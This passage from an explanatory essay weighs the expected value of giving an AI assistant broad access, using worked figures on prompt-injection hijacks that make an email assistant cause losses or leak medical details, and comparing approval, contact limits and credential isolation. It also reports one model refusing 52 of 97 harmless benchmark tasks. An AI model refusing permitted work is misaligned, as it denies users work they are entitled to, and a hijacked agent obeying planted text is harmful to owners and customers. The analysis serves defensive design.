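Suppose also that there is a 0.5 per cent chance each month that an attacker uses the sending tool to cause a $50,000 loss. The expected monthly loss is 0.005 × $50,000, or $250, so the owner comes out $417 ahead. With the same benefit and probability but a possible loss of $500,000, the expected monthly loss is $2,500 and the owner comes out $1,833 behind.

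The owner can break even at a monthly probability of

p = monthly benefit ÷ possible loss

This is about 1.3 per cent for the $50,000 loss and 0.13 per cent for the $500,000 loss.

The owner can also choose something between full access and none. Approving each message might take 15 seconds, which adds up to 50 minutes a month and costs $33. For an inattentive owner, the table uses the testers' rate of 13.6 per cent, though that rate comes from coding commands rather than email. It assumes that an attentive owner catches 90 per cent of attacks. It also assumes that limiting mail to existing contacts would give up 20 of the 200 tasks and reduce the worst loss to $5,000.

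| Arrangement | Net monthly value, $50,000 loss | Net monthly value, $500,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| No sending | $0 | $0 |
| Free sending | $417 | −$1,833 |
| Approval, owner catches 13.6% | $417 | −$1,527 |
| Approval, owner catches 90% | $608 | $383 |
| Existing contacts only | $575 | $575 |

For the smaller loss, approval by an inattentive owner is worth almost the same as no approval, because the time it takes cancels out the little protection it gives. Limiting the recipients is nearly as good as having an attentive owner, and it doesn't rely on the owner staying attentive. Sending without that limit allows 20 more tasks, worth $67, but adds $225 in expected losses.

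### When the average is the wrong guide

The calculation treats a 0.5 per cent chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a $250 bill. That works for someone who can absorb the loss, because good months eventually pay for the bad one. A $500,000 loss would put a shop with $100,000 in reserves out of business, so the shop can't average it out. Over five years, a monthly chance of 0.5 per cent becomes 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26 per cent. Few owners would accept a one in four chance of bankruptcy to save 17 hours a month, even if the possible loss were small enough for the average to look favourable.

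Insurance can spread a loss like this across many shops, but less reliably if the same malicious text can hijack thousands of assistants in one week. Also, if the assistant leaks customers' medical details, the $50,000 the owner pays for claims and repairs can't make those details secret again, and it may not cover the customers' losses.

The probability is even less reliable. Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave attack success rates about sixty times apart. If the shop owner knows only that the monthly chance is between 0.05 and 3 per cent, the expected loss on $50,000 could be anything from $25 to $1,500. The benefit of $667 falls within that range, so the owner can't tell which is larger. The chance may also rise with the amount of money the assistant can reach, because more money attracts more attackers.

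The break-even probability is still useful because the owner can ask whether the true probability is plausibly below 0.13 per cent without knowing what it is. If nobody can tell, a tighter limit on the possible loss helps more than a better estimate of the probability.

### The case for broad access

The benefits of broad access are regular and fairly easy to see, while most of the losses it might cause are hypothetical. Part of a general agent's value also comes from tasks that nobody anticipated when writing its permissions. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes than others. The teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway, but even half that gain would outweigh many small risks.

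Strict limits can also backfire by leading people to switch them off. Anthropic describes the payroll company Gusto adopting auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. A moderate limit may prevent more damage than a strict one if people are more likely to leave it on.

Better models strengthen the case further. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks on office and travel tasks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so CaMeL's restrictions reduced usefulness there without measurably improving security. They warn that the result may be due more to the attacks in the benchmark than to the model. Relying on a model's own caution can also reduce usefulness. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks.

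The case is strongest where broad access doesn't allow broad damage. Claude Code's web version gives the agent full control of an isolated machine but keeps the user's credentials outside it. When the agent submits code, separate software checks that the destination is permitted before adding the credential. A hijacked agent can wreck the machine and write bad code, but there are no user credentials on the machine for it to steal. The programmer loses little, because most programming can be done on a copy of the project. The shop owner can't have the agent work on a copy of the mailbox, because its replies would never reach customers.
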